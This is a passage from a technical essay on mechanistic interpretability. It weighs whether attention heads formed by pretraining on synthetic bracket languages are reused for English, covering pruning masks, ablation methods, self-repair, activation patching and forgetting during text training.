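The p-value far below 0.001 applies to only one trained model, whereas a fair test would treat each trained model as one data point. Suppose researchers train three models with a bracket phase and three without, and measure the advantage of the bracket heads in each. If the phase has no effect, there is still a 1 in 20 chance that the three bracket models will have the three largest advantages, because there are 20 ways to choose three models out of six. With five models of each kind, the chance is 1 in 252. This experiment is feasible at 160 million parameters, where one run takes 10,000 steps.

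Each model would also need several mask searches, or a difference between two models might come from the pruning seed.

### A subnetwork found on English

Another way to ask whether English uses the bracket heads is to run the same search on English, after training on C4, and count the heads that the two masks share. With 72 heads in each mask, two masks drawn at random from 144 heads share on average

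72 × 72 / 144 = 36

heads, with a standard deviation of

√(72 × ½ × ½ × 72/143) ≈ 3.0

where the factor 72/143 corrects for the fact that no head can be drawn twice. Chance alone therefore gives an overlap between 30 and 42 about 95% of the time. An overlap of 48 would be four standard deviations above chance, although it may look unimpressive, since each mask would still contain 24 heads that the other lacks.

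The expected overlap also depends on how the kept heads are distributed across layers. If both masks keep 10 heads in each of the first six layers and 2 in each of the others, the expected overlap is 10 × 10/12 ≈ 8.3 heads in an early layer and 2 × 2/12 ≈ 0.3 in a late one, or 52 in all. That is more than five standard deviations above the 36 expected when layers are ignored, but it would arise only because both searches keep more heads in early layers.

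Smaller masks would make the overlap count more informative. Two random sets of 14 heads, each about a tenth of the model's heads, share 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.1. If the 14 most important bracket heads and the 14 most important English heads had seven in common, the overlap would be hard to explain by chance, and a researcher could examine the seven one by one.

The English mask would also give an upper limit on the improvement, which the published comparison lacks. The loss is 4.76 with random halves and 4.23 with the bracket heads, but nobody knows how low it could go with the best 72 heads. If the English mask reached 4.00, the bracket heads would achieve 0.53 of a possible 0.76 reduction, or 70%. If it reached 3.80, they would achieve 55%.

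Overlap alone cannot show how much function two circuits share, because a moderate overlap is compatible with a lot or a little. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) compares the circuits for pairs of tasks by counting shared components and by running one task with the other's circuit. The circuits for recalling a country's capital and for naming a thing's category had an overlap of 0.58. The category circuit preserved 0.61 of the model's performance on capitals, but the capital circuit preserved only 0.2 of its performance on categories. Two variants of a number-comparison task had a similar overlap, 0.64, and each circuit did well on the other's task.

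### The answer depends on the kind of ablation

Resample ablation, an alternative to zero and mean ablation, replaces a head's output with its output on another input. Mean and resample ablation both keep whatever part of the output is the same for all inputs, while zero ablation removes it. A head that always makes common words such as "the" slightly more likely could therefore look important under zero ablation and useless under the other two.

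Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, show that the correct circuit depends on the ablation method even in a tiny transformer whose weights come from a fully known program instead of training. At each position, the model outputs the fraction of characters so far that are x. One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. The model fails when this connection is zero-ablated, so the connection belongs to the circuit under that method. Resample ablation replaces the position information with identical information, so the output doesn't change and the connection is not part of the circuit.

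They also tested a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small. It completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". The usual measure is the share of the full model's preference that survives when only the circuit works:

faithfulness = (preference for "Mary" over "John" with the circuit alone) / (the same preference in the full model) × 100%

Preference here means the difference between the scores that the model gives the two names before it turns scores into probabilities. A circuit that preserves a difference of 2.6 out of 3.0 has a faithfulness of 87%, which is also the value that the discoverers of the circuit reported. Miller and colleagues changed one choice at a time:

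- Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation.
- Disabling connections between components, instead of whole components, gave much higher scores. With ablation at the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median was well over 100%, which means that the circuit alone preferred "Mary" more strongly than the full model did.
- Ablating at every token position lowered the scores.
- Averaging over more sentences to compute the mean raised the scores.

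The scores also varied widely from sentence to sentence, so a circuit can fail on many sentences even when its average score is good. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier circuit studies, and no two used the same methods.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found a similar sensitivity in a related method. Activation patching runs a model on a corrupted prompt and restores the output of one component from the original prompt. The prompt can be corrupted by adding random noise to key words or by replacing them with others of the same kind, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". In GPT-2 XL, noise made the middle feed-forward layers look two to five times as important for recalling facts as replacing words did. In GPT-2 small, one head that earlier work had found helpful appeared to hurt the model under noise. Noise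 also disrupted heads that copy names. These heads normally put 58% of their attention on the right name, but with noise they put 26% on one name and 21% on the other. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend replacing words, which keeps the inputs similar to those the model has seen before.

Newer studies still use different methods. Hanna and colleagues (2025) swap in outputs from contrasting sentences, while Sashida and colleagues flatten attention. The choice of test inputs also matters. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports scores for two "Mary" task circuits on the standard two-person sentences. The circuit found on a variant of the sentences labelled "filler" scored 0.33, while the circuit found on the standard sentences themselves scored 0.07. Both scores are low, and both circuits contain only 5% of the connections, so the difference may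 reflect weak circuits more than the task.

Hu and colleagues used mean ablation throughout, but they do not specify in the main text which texts the average covers. Brackets and C4 would give very different averages, and an average over brackets could give the later layers values that never occur in English. The same kind of damage affects the random masks, so the comparison with them is more reliable than the individual losses. The gap of 0.53 would probably keep its sign under another kind of ablation, but its size might change considerably. Repeating the comparison with resampled outputs would take little compute, since it needs no further training.

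### Self-repair

Ablation can also understate a component's importance, because other parts of the network may compensate for its loss. McGrath and colleagues found this in a language model given 1,209 prompts that asked for facts, such as the sport that Honus Wagner plays. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, could not explain the compensation because the model was trained without it.

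The Hydra Effect (McGrath et al., 2023) measured how much each layer contributed directly to the score of the model's preferred answer on each prompt. It then replaced one attention layer's output with that layer's output on other prompts and measured every layer again. In the paper's examples, a later attention layer contributed more after the ablation. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the preferred answer's score, lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. So if a layer adds 2.0 to the preferred answer's score, disabling it might lower the score by only 0.6, and a researcher who looked only at the final output would underestimate the layer's contribution.

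The experiment disabled whole layers on one kind of task, so it is uncertain how much individual heads compensate for each other on grammar. Two results in this dispute look like compensation, though. In GPT-2 XL, flattening both of Sashida and colleagues' groups of heads, for direct and for indirect links, lowered BLiMP by 7.11 points, more than 6.16, the sum of the drops when each group was flattened separately. LAMBADA shows the same pattern, with a joint drop of 32.99 against a sum of 29.87. If the groups worked independently, the joint drop should be no larger than the sum, and smaller if they had heads in common. The excess suggests that each group partly compensates for the loss of the other. The pruning test also fits this explanation, since removing the last 36 bracket heads did about twice as much damage as removing the first 36.

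Compensation would distort the pruning test. If two heads can do the same job, the penalty on extra heads makes the search keep only one, and the other ends up in the complement although it is just as capable. A random half of the heads excludes both about a quarter of the time, while the bracket mask always keeps one. Part of the bracket mask's advantage may therefore come from covering every job, even if its heads are no better than the equivalent heads it leaves out. The advantage is still evidence that the jobs matter for English, but it is weaker evidence about those particular heads.

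### Several circuits for one behaviour

In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data allow only one set of values for its parameters. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) finds that, by the usual standards, explanations of neural networks are not identifiable in this sense. Several circuits can reproduce a network's behaviour exactly, and a single circuit can have several valid interpretations. Even if a researcher starts from an algorithm and looks for it in the network, more than one algorithm can match perfectly, and one algorithm can match several parts of the network equally well.

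There are roughly 10⁴² possible head masks. Even if only one in 10³⁰ predicted brackets as well as the published mask, there would be a trillion equally good masks, and the search returns one of them.

This problem does little harm to the claim that the bracket heads matter for English, because any mask that was chosen without looking at English and is better than random is evidence for that claim. But it makes naming individual heads as the bracket mechanism risky, and it means that a list of heads doesn't show what they compute. The 72 heads might count, look up matching brackets, or do some of each, and the mask is compatible with all of these. Wen and colleagues' small k-Dyck models had very different attention patterns despite nearly the same accuracy, so the problem does arise in practice for brackets.

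Researchers have no settled standard for choosing between competing explanations. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, describes the field's standards as still evolving and proposes a common framework for evaluating claims about mechanisms.

### What the pruning test does rule out

Despite these many gaps, the comparison with random masks rules out several explanations. If the bracket phase had helped only by improving the feed-forward layers, or by scaling all the weights evenly, the bracket heads should have done no better than random ones. Their advantage is also too large to come from an unlucky draw of random masks.

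The bracket mask and its complement each keep half of the heads, but the complement has a loss of 5.9 on C4, which means its predictions are very poor. The bracket mask therefore doesn't preserve English simply because it keeps many heads, and the heads outside it cannot replace the ones inside.

Hu and colleagues chose the mask before the model had seen any English, so they cannot have tuned it to the test. Their result is therefore better protected against overfitting than those of the many circuit studies that find and evaluate a circuit on the same task. But rejecting their null hypothesis does not show that the model reuses a mechanism for hierarchy. The heads important for brackets are probably more important for English than most, at least in this model. It is still unclear whether training on brackets made them so, which the plain-model control could answer in a few days of computing.

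### Swapping activations between matched inputs

Testing whether the heads do the same computation takes a different kind of experiment from ablation. A good start would be activation patching, using activations from a sentence with some words changed, because it shows what information a head carries as well as whether the model's output depends on it.

1. Run the model on "The keys on the cabinet" and store the output of every head.
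2. Run it on "The key on the cabinet" and measure its preference for "are" over "is".
3. Run it on "The key on the cabinet" again, but replace the output of one head with the stored output from the plural sentence.

The effect of the head is the share of the preference that the swap restores:

effect = (P_swapped − P_singular) / (P_plural − P_singular)

where P is the score of "are" minus the score of "is". If P is 3 for the plural sentence, −3 for the singular one and −1 after the swap, the effect is (−1 + 3)/(3 + 3), or one third. This head would carry a good part of the information that the subject is plural.

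Brackets allow the same experiment. Two strings could be identical except that one has a single open bracket of kind 3 and the other a single open bracket of kind 17. Using the weights saved at the end of the bracket phase, a researcher could replace one head's output on the second string with its output on the first and check whether probability shifts from closing bracket 17 to closing bracket 3. If the same head also shifts the verb in the model trained on English, it would carry the identity of an open dependency in both models. That would be much stronger evidence of a reused mechanism than any result from masking heads. Models trained without a bracket phase would again be needed for comparison.

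The swap would not show how the head gets its information, but comparing the effects of flattening its attention and mean-ablating it could. Flattening barely affects a head that counts but breaks one that looks up a particular word, while mean ablation disables both. If a head still works with flattened attention at the end of the bracket phase but not at the end of English training, the way it gets its information has changed.

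### Looking for a shared variable

*Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) describes a more direct test of whether two tasks share a computation. The researcher proposes an intermediate quantity that the model might compute, such as whether the subject is singular or plural. The method searches for a small set of neurons whose outputs cluster by that quantity. If disabling these neurons breaks the model's behaviour, the model was using the quantity.

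One ablation experiment used a small transformer trained on two arithmetic tasks. Both tasks use the remainder of a number a after division by 29. The first also needs a remainder of b, and the second a remainder of c. Disabling the neurons that compute the remainder of a destroyed performance on both tasks, regardless of which task was used to find those neurons. Disabling the neurons for b destroyed performance on the first task but left some on the second, and disabling the neurons for c did the reverse. One would expect this pattern if the two tasks share one computation and each also has its own. A standard competing method, which erases information from the model's internal state, did not detect it.

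The bracket model and the English model might both track which dependencies are still open. A search on the bracket model would look for neurons that separate strings by the kinds of bracket open, and a search on the English model would look for neurons that separate sentences by the number of a subject whose verb has not yet appeared. If the syntax view is right, disabling the neurons found on brackets should hurt agreement across a long gap more than it hurts recall of a repeated word list. Lepori and colleagues also found circuits for subject–verb agreement and for words like "herself" in GPT-2, so the method works on real grammar. However, it assumes that the neurons it finds do nothing else, which they call unlikely to be completely true.

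### Scoring each circuit on the other tasks

An easier test would extend an existing experiment. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) finds a circuit for each of a set of tasks, then scores every circuit on every other task under both mean and zero ablation. The resulting grid shows which circuits can replace others.

For the bracket dispute, the grid could have four tasks: brackets, subject–verb agreement, binding and word-list retrieval. Hu and colleagues have already covered part of one row by scoring the bracket heads on BLiMP, which includes agreement and binding, and on the loss on C4. In the main text, they report no retrieval score for these heads and do not break down the random masks' scores by phenomenon. Suppose a random mask keeps 60% of the model's performance on both agreement and retrieval. If the bracket mask keeps 85% on agreement and 65% on retrieval, the bracket heads matter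 more for grammar than for memory. The reverse result would support the retrieval account, whose evidence so far comes only from the scores of whole models.

The opposite direction is also worth testing, since the results for capitals and categories were so lopsided. The test would apply the heads found on agreement to the weights saved at the end of the bracket phase. It would use those weights because Stern and colleagues found that models soon get worse at predicting synthetic data once they train on text.

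### From one model to others

These tests were all run on particular trained models, but the claim at issue is about transformers in general. Trott describes five ways a finding about one model might hold in another, and the table shows how they apply to bracket heads.

| Kind of correspondence | What it would mean for bracket heads |
|---|---|
| Functional | Other models also have heads that matter for both brackets and English |
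| Developmental | The heads form at a similar point in training |
| Positional | The heads sit in similar layers, or at a similar relative depth |
| Relational | The heads interact with other heads in the same way, for example by reading the output of counting heads in an earlier layer |
| Configurational | The heads' weights have a similar geometry |

An ablation mask lists the positions of heads, and position is the part least likely to carry over between models. Trott checked this with heads that attend to the previous token, in Pythia models of four sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds for each. In every size the heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps, and a single curve over training time explained 95% of the variation between all the models. Larger models developed the heads somewhat earlier and more strongly. The heads' positions varied considerably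 more than their timing, between seeds and especially between sizes.

To repeat the pruning test on new seeds, researchers should search for a new mask in each model and compare how much each one outperforms random masks. Applying the published list of heads to a new model would mostly test whether heads with the same function happen to have the same index. Previous-token heads are also an easy case because they are simple and useful for almost any text. Heads that track open dependencies may be less regular.

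Given the developmental result, the 160-million-parameter experiment may have ended too early to test English heads. In Trott's models, 1,000 steps correspond to about two billion tokens, and Trott cites several studies in which specialized circuits begin to form between two and ten billion tokens. Hu and colleagues' small model stopped after about 0.7 billion tokens, though it took 10,000 smaller steps. If the number of tokens determines when heads form, most English heads had not yet formed when they were tested, and the bracket heads may have seemed important because there were few English heads to compare them with. If the number of steps determines it, the English heads had plenty of time to form. Repeating the pruning test at several points in a longer training run would distinguish these possibilities.

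## What survives natural-language training

After 10,000 steps of training on English, the bracket heads in Hu and colleagues' model still mattered more than random heads for predicting English. Stern and colleagues found that a model starts losing its skill at brackets as soon as training on text begins. They take this as evidence against the idea that what a model learns in the first phase, on synthetic data, persists, because a model that kept it should keep at least part of its ability on that data.

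Hu and colleagues disabled half of the heads and measured the loss on English, while Stern and colleagues left every head active and measured the loss on the synthetic data, so both results can be right. If they are, it is unclear what the surviving heads still do.

### The retention experiment

Stern and colleagues usually replace the small bracket vocabulary with the English one when text training begins, which leaves the model with no tokens for brackets. For this experiment they gave every model a single vocabulary, with the usual 65,536 tokens plus extra ones for brackets and NCA patches, so they could follow the loss on k-Shuffle Dyck, NCA data and computer code throughout training. Each run used 2.7 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, enough to train the larger models on roughly five billion tokens.

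The experiment compared two schedules that used the same compute on the synthetic data or code. In one, the first 5% of the compute went to that data and the rest to web text. In the other, the data made up 5% of every batch.

When models trained on the formal-language data before natural-language text, they learned to predict all three kinds, but their loss on each began to rise as soon as training switched to text. When batches mixed the two, the loss on the formal-language data kept falling until the end of training. A model of this size can therefore have both skills at once, and it loses the earlier one because the formal-language data stops.

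Hu and colleagues suggested that mixing brackets into the text might work better than a separate phase. In this experiment, mixing lowered the loss on text compared with putting the data first, but the difference was not significant for every kind of data. If forgetting were the main reason why training on brackets isn't worthwhile, preventing it should have helped more.

The comparison on text is rough, though, because two of the three pairs of models had different settings. The model trained on brackets first had 21 layers and a learning rate of 0.03 on text, while the one trained on brackets and text together had 24 layers and a rate of 0.015. The two NCA models also had different learning rates. Only the two code models had identical settings. None of the six models was trained on text alone, so the experiment cannot show whether mixing in 5% brackets is better than leaving them out.

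The bracket phase also used a learning rate of 0.00003, a thousandth of the rate on text, which started at its full value. The larger updates on text could quickly erase anything learned from brackets. Hu and colleagues raised the rate on text gradually over 1,000 steps, so their models may have forgotten more slowly. The jump in learning rate cannot be the whole explanation, because the code model kept one schedule throughout and its loss on code also rose.

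### What the code results add

Stern and colleagues anticipate the objection that a model naturally gets worse at brackets when it no longer needs to predict bracket tokens, so the decline is not evidence about its underlying skills. They respond with their results on code. Most tokens in code, such as those in comments and variable names, also occur in ordinary text, so the model keeps learning to predict them. The loss on code rose anyway, and they infer that text training gradually overwrites what the model learned from code.

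Their fixed-budget runs support this. They scored the finished models on code that none of the models had trained on. The table compares models trained only on text with models that used the first 5% of their compute to train on code, under a single learning-rate schedule. Scores are in bits per byte, and lower is better.

| First phase | 10¹⁸ operations | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 9 × 10¹⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.944 ± 0.026 | 1.708 ± 0.079 | 1.670 ± 0.035 |
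| Code, 5% | 1.889 ± 0.036 | 1.749 ± 0.030 | 1.657 ± 0.059 |

The code phase helped a little at two budgets and hurt at the other, but the differences were about as large as the spread between seeds. By the end of training, a model that had started on code was hardly better at code than one that had not.

Some of the heads may still have survived. In English, the word "return" often comes before "to", while in a program it comes before a variable name or a value. Training on English text shifts the prediction towards "to", which raises the loss on code even if a head that finds recently used variable names still works perfectly. The loss on code depends on every step from input to output, so it doesn't show which step failed.

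### How bracket heads could outlast the bracket skill

The output layer is probably the most fragile part of the bracket circuit. At every position, training raises the score of the token that comes next and lowers every other token's score in proportion to the probability the model gave it. The text contains no bracket tokens, so training only lowers their scores, whatever the attention heads do.

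The loss on a bracket string splits into two parts:

loss = −ln(P) + loss among brackets

Here P is the total probability that the model gives to bracket tokens, and the second term is the loss after rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1. Stern and colleagues use 128 kinds of bracket, or 256 symbols. The best possible predictor has a loss of about 4.0 on these strings, and a model that ignores the earlier symbols has a loss of 5.55. If a model still divides its probability among the brackets perfectly after text training, but gives them only 1% in total, its loss is 4.0 + 4.6 = 8.6. This is much worse than guessing among the brackets, even though the model's heads track the open brackets as well as before.

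The heads may instead stay important but switch tasks, for example from counting brackets to looking up the subject of a verb. The model would permanently lose the bracket skill, but the bracket training could still have helped by giving text training a better starting point than random weights.

Stern and colleagues usually discard the bracket vocabulary at the start of text training, which immediately removes the model's ability to predict brackets. Their models still showed gains at 50 and 100 million tokens of text. Those gains therefore cannot depend on the models remaining good at brackets, so a rising bracket loss is weak evidence that a model has lost whatever helped it.

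### Measurements that would decide

The table shows what to expect under each possibility. The last column is the advantage of the bracket heads over random heads when the model predicts English.

| What text training does to the bracket heads | Total bracket loss | Loss among brackets | Bracket loss after refitting the output layer | Advantage on English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves their computation alone | Rises | Stays near 4.0 | Returns to about 4.0 | Remains |
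| Gives them a new function | Rises | Rises | Stays well above 4.0 | Remains |
| Overwrites them and relies on other heads | Rises | Rises | Stays well above 4.0 | Disappears |

Stern and colleagues' result is consistent with every row, and Hu and colleagues' result rules out only the last. The loss among brackets would be the easiest measurement to add, because it requires scoring the models differently but no further training.

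Refitting the output layer takes slightly more work. A researcher would freeze a model at the end of text training, then train only its output weights for bracket tokens on new bracket strings. If the loss returned to about 4.0, the heads and feed-forward layers would still be doing the bracket computation. If it didn't, either could be at fault, and training the feed-forward layers as well would help show which. If the loss then recovered, the heads would still be delivering the information, but the later steps would have stopped using it.

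A model trained only on text has no useful input vectors for brackets either, so a fair comparison would refit the input and output vectors in both models. If the bracket model reached 4.1 and the text model only 4.9, something specific to brackets would have survived. If both reached 4.1, training on text alone would have produced heads that can count brackets.

The three accounts of the gain lead to different predictions. Under the subnetworks hypothesis, heads formed on brackets later represent the structure of English, which best fits the first row. If training on brackets teaches retrieval, the heads should also keep working, since heads that find earlier tokens are constantly useful in English, but their advantage should be larger on repeated word lists than on grammar. If the gain comes from better-scaled weights, the bracket model should recover no better than the text model.

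Hu and colleagues applied their mask only at the end of training. Applying it at every checkpoint, and testing the same checkpoints on brackets, would show whether the selected heads' importance for English declines along with the model's skill at brackets. If, for example, the loss on brackets rose from 4.1 to 5.5 in the first 500 steps of text training while the mask's advantage on English never fell, text training would have reused the positions of those heads but not their original function.

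### Which weights carry the gain

Hu and colleagues transfer every weight, while Lee and colleagues and Stern and colleagues use fresh embeddings and a fresh output layer. No published experiment on brackets compares these two methods with everything else kept equal.

Evidence suggests that pretraining on bracket strings can help even after the learned embeddings are discarded. Lee and colleagues trained 1.6-billion-parameter models on strings with 128 kinds of bracket, reset the embeddings and output layer, and then trained the models on text, mathematics or code. The table gives the perplexity on each.

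| Training data | No first phase | Brackets first | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 14.66 | 14.36 | 2.0% |
| Mathematics | 8.11 | 7.91 | 2.5% |
| Code | 1.92 | 1.85 | 3.6% |

Hu and colleagues' whole-model transfer lowered perplexity by about 3.8% on web text, but in a model a tenth of the size, so the difference is weak evidence about the embeddings. Vectors for meaningless symbols are unlikely to help much with English words. These gains also come from models whose embeddings start at the large scale that Stern and colleagues found to handicap plain models, so a better initialization might shrink the gains.

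Lee and colleagues reset one type of weight at a time after NCA training and found that the attention weights mattered most, whether the model then trained on web text or code. Resetting the feed-forward layers and the normalization weights, which rescale the numbers between layers, improved results on web text but made almost no difference on code.

Lee and colleagues conclude that attention learns general ways of tracking dependencies and inferring rules, while feed-forward layers store facts about a particular kind of data. This division may not hold for brackets, because feed-forward layers help predict them by turning an average of past symbols into a list of the kinds of bracket still open, and nobody has published the same reset experiment for brackets. If it did hold, Hu and colleagues' test, which disabled only attention heads, would have missed little.

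The damage from resetting attention could still come from losing the scale of its weights. Lee and colleagues tried to rule this out with a 400-million-parameter model. They gave new models the same first-order statistics as models trained on NCA data, but not the trained weights. They also tried a formula that imitates attention patterns typical of trained transformers.

| Starting weights | Perplexity on web text |
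|---|---|
| Random | 17.83 |
| Random, with the statistics of NCA-trained weights | 17.77 |
| Formula imitating trained attention | 17.81 |
| NCA-trained | 16.32 |

The first-order statistics of the trained weights recovered only 4% of the gain, which is the best evidence that the arrangement of those weights matters. However, "first-order statistics" would normally mean averages, which leave out the spread of the weights, and better scaling would change that spread. Stern and colleagues closed the gap by changing the spread of the embeddings when they reproduced the same 400-million-parameter setting. Shuffling the numbers within each trained weight matrix would be a stricter test because it would also preserve the spread.

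Lee and colleagues found that models trained first on NCA data keep a distinct attention pattern through a long stretch of text training. They measured how far back each layer attends, averaging the distances by attention weight. In models trained only on text, early layers attended far back and later layers attended locally. Models trained first on NCA data had the opposite pattern.

This measurement shows that two models with different training histories end up organized differently, but a lasting effect of initialization could also produce that difference. It does not identify any head that performs the same function before and after text training. It is still some evidence against the idea that text training simply overwrites the first phase, because a model that had completely lost its synthetic skills would be less likely to keep an unusual division of functions between its layers.

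### How much bracket training helps

Hu and colleagues found that too long a bracket phase hurts performance on English. For the three Dyck languages, as that phase grew from 500 to 4,000 steps, the loss on English roughly followed a U-shape, first falling and then rising. This conflicts with the idea that brackets build useful heads and text training merely preserves them, because a longer bracket phase should then do no harm.

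The shortest bracket phase tested, 500 steps, worked best for k-Shuffle Dyck. The only shorter condition was no bracket phase, which did worse, so the best length may be under 500 steps.

The learning rate changes along with the length, which makes the curve harder to read. It rises to 0.0005 over the first 1,000 steps, so a 500-step phase ends at half the peak. Adding up the rates over all the steps gives a rough measure of how far the weights can move:

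- 500 steps: ½ × 500 × 0.00025 ≈ 0.06
- 1,000 steps: ½ × 1,000 × 0.0005 = 0.25
- 4,000 steps: 0.25 + 3,000 × 0.000275 ≈ 1.1

The last line uses the average learning rate as it falls from its peak to a tenth of that value. Eight times as many steps allow the weights to move about 17 times as far, and the harm may come from this movement rather than from seeing too many brackets. Yamaguchi and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their bracket phase had only 500 steps but about a billion tokens, four times as many as Hu and colleagues' longest phase, and it still helped on general benchmarks. Larger models may also tolerate more brackets.

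In Stern and colleagues' searches, the best bracket phase was 20 million tokens long with 50 million tokens of text, but 1 billion tokens long with 100 million tokens of text. The best NCA phase length varied less, at 500 million tokens for both of these amounts of text and 100 million for 1 billion tokens of text. The erratic bracket results suggest that the loss hardly depends on phase length over a wide range, so small random differences determine which length gives the lowest loss.

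An experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests why a long phase might hurt. They trained a model only on NCA data and measured its loss on English throughout training. Because the model had no English vocabulary, they replaced the distinct tokens of each English text with NCA tokens. The loss on English improved slightly at first, but later diverged from the loss on NCA data. The same NCA token could stand for different words in different texts, so the early improvement cannot come from knowledge of words. It more likely comes from something general, such as expecting tokens to recur.

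The early steps of synthetic training may teach skills that are also useful for English, and the later steps may teach details that training on text has to undo. The point where more synthetic training starts to hurt seems to depend on the data. With 10 or 15 possible states per cell, the benefit of neural cellular automata (NCA) data peaked at an intermediate amount, but with two states it kept growing.

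Running the pruning test after different lengths of bracket training would help show whether the bracket heads explain this curve. If reuse causes the gain, the heads' advantage on English should shrink in models trained on brackets for too long. If the heads instead became more important as the gain disappeared, their importance would not be evidence that they help. They might matter only because text training started from those weights.

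### How hierarchical data builds heads

Heads that survive training on text may also be ones that would have formed from text alone. Wang and colleagues found that ordinary training on text creates bracket-matching heads. Heads that attend to the previous token appear at a predictable point in training. Training on brackets first might only make such heads form earlier. If so, the gain should fade as models trained only on text catch up, as it did by a billion tokens in Stern and colleagues' best-initialized models.

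In *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) examined which properties of the data make heads form. They built two artificial languages with the same segments and similar surface statistics. In the hierarchical language, each sequence has a hidden topic, each segment has a hidden subtopic that depends on the topic, and the last token of a segment depends on both. To predict that token well, a model has to combine clues from several segments. The flat language has no overall topic, so earlier segments don't help.

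Identical small transformers were trained on two languages, one hierarchical and one flat. Induction heads, which copy what followed an earlier match, formed in the models trained on the hierarchical language and hardly at all in those trained on the flat one. The same was true of function vectors, which are internal summaries of a task that can steer a model's predictions, and of self-repair between heads. All three differences were large and consistent across random seeds.

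A larger experiment compared two models trained on synthetic text with OLMo-1B, an open model trained on real text. One was trained on text from a grammar that builds documents from sentences and sentences from subjects, verbs and objects. The other was trained on strings in which each token depends only on the few before it. Induction heads appeared abruptly in the grammar model after about 6,000 steps, on a path similar to OLMo-1B's, and never appeared in the other synthetic model.

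By about 4,000 steps, the grammar model gave most of its probability to grammatically possible tokens. Its internal representations came to reflect the full parse tree only later. Rohweder and colleagues tested this by estimating the distance between words in the tree from the distance between their representations. In layers 5 to 10, the tree reconstructed from these estimates eventually shared about 90% of its links with the true one.

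These results fit both main views of what brackets teach. The grammar produced a representation of syntactic structure, as the syntax view predicts, and heads that copy from earlier tokens, as the retrieval view predicts. The experiments can't separate the two views, because the flat data lack hierarchy and also give a model little use for distant context. Hu and colleagues' imitation bracket strings have the same weakness. NCA data contain no grammar but still produced many heads that look for earlier matches, so a need for distant context seems to be enough to form such heads.

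Rohweder and colleagues did not continue training on English, so their study does not show whether any of these heads would survive it. Steps are not directly comparable between the two studies, but if heads take thousands of steps to form, the bracket heads may have been only partly formed when text training began after Hu and colleagues' 500-step phase. The mask would then have marked heads that were starting to specialize, and text training would have determined what most of them became.

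The self-repair result complicates the comparison with a model that never saw brackets. If hierarchical data make heads better at compensating for one another, a bracket-trained model may lose less performance than a plain model when some of its heads are disabled. Comparing the two models by pruning could then make the bracket heads look less important than they are. Swapping activations in both models would be less affected by this problem, because it measures the information a head carries without removing the head.
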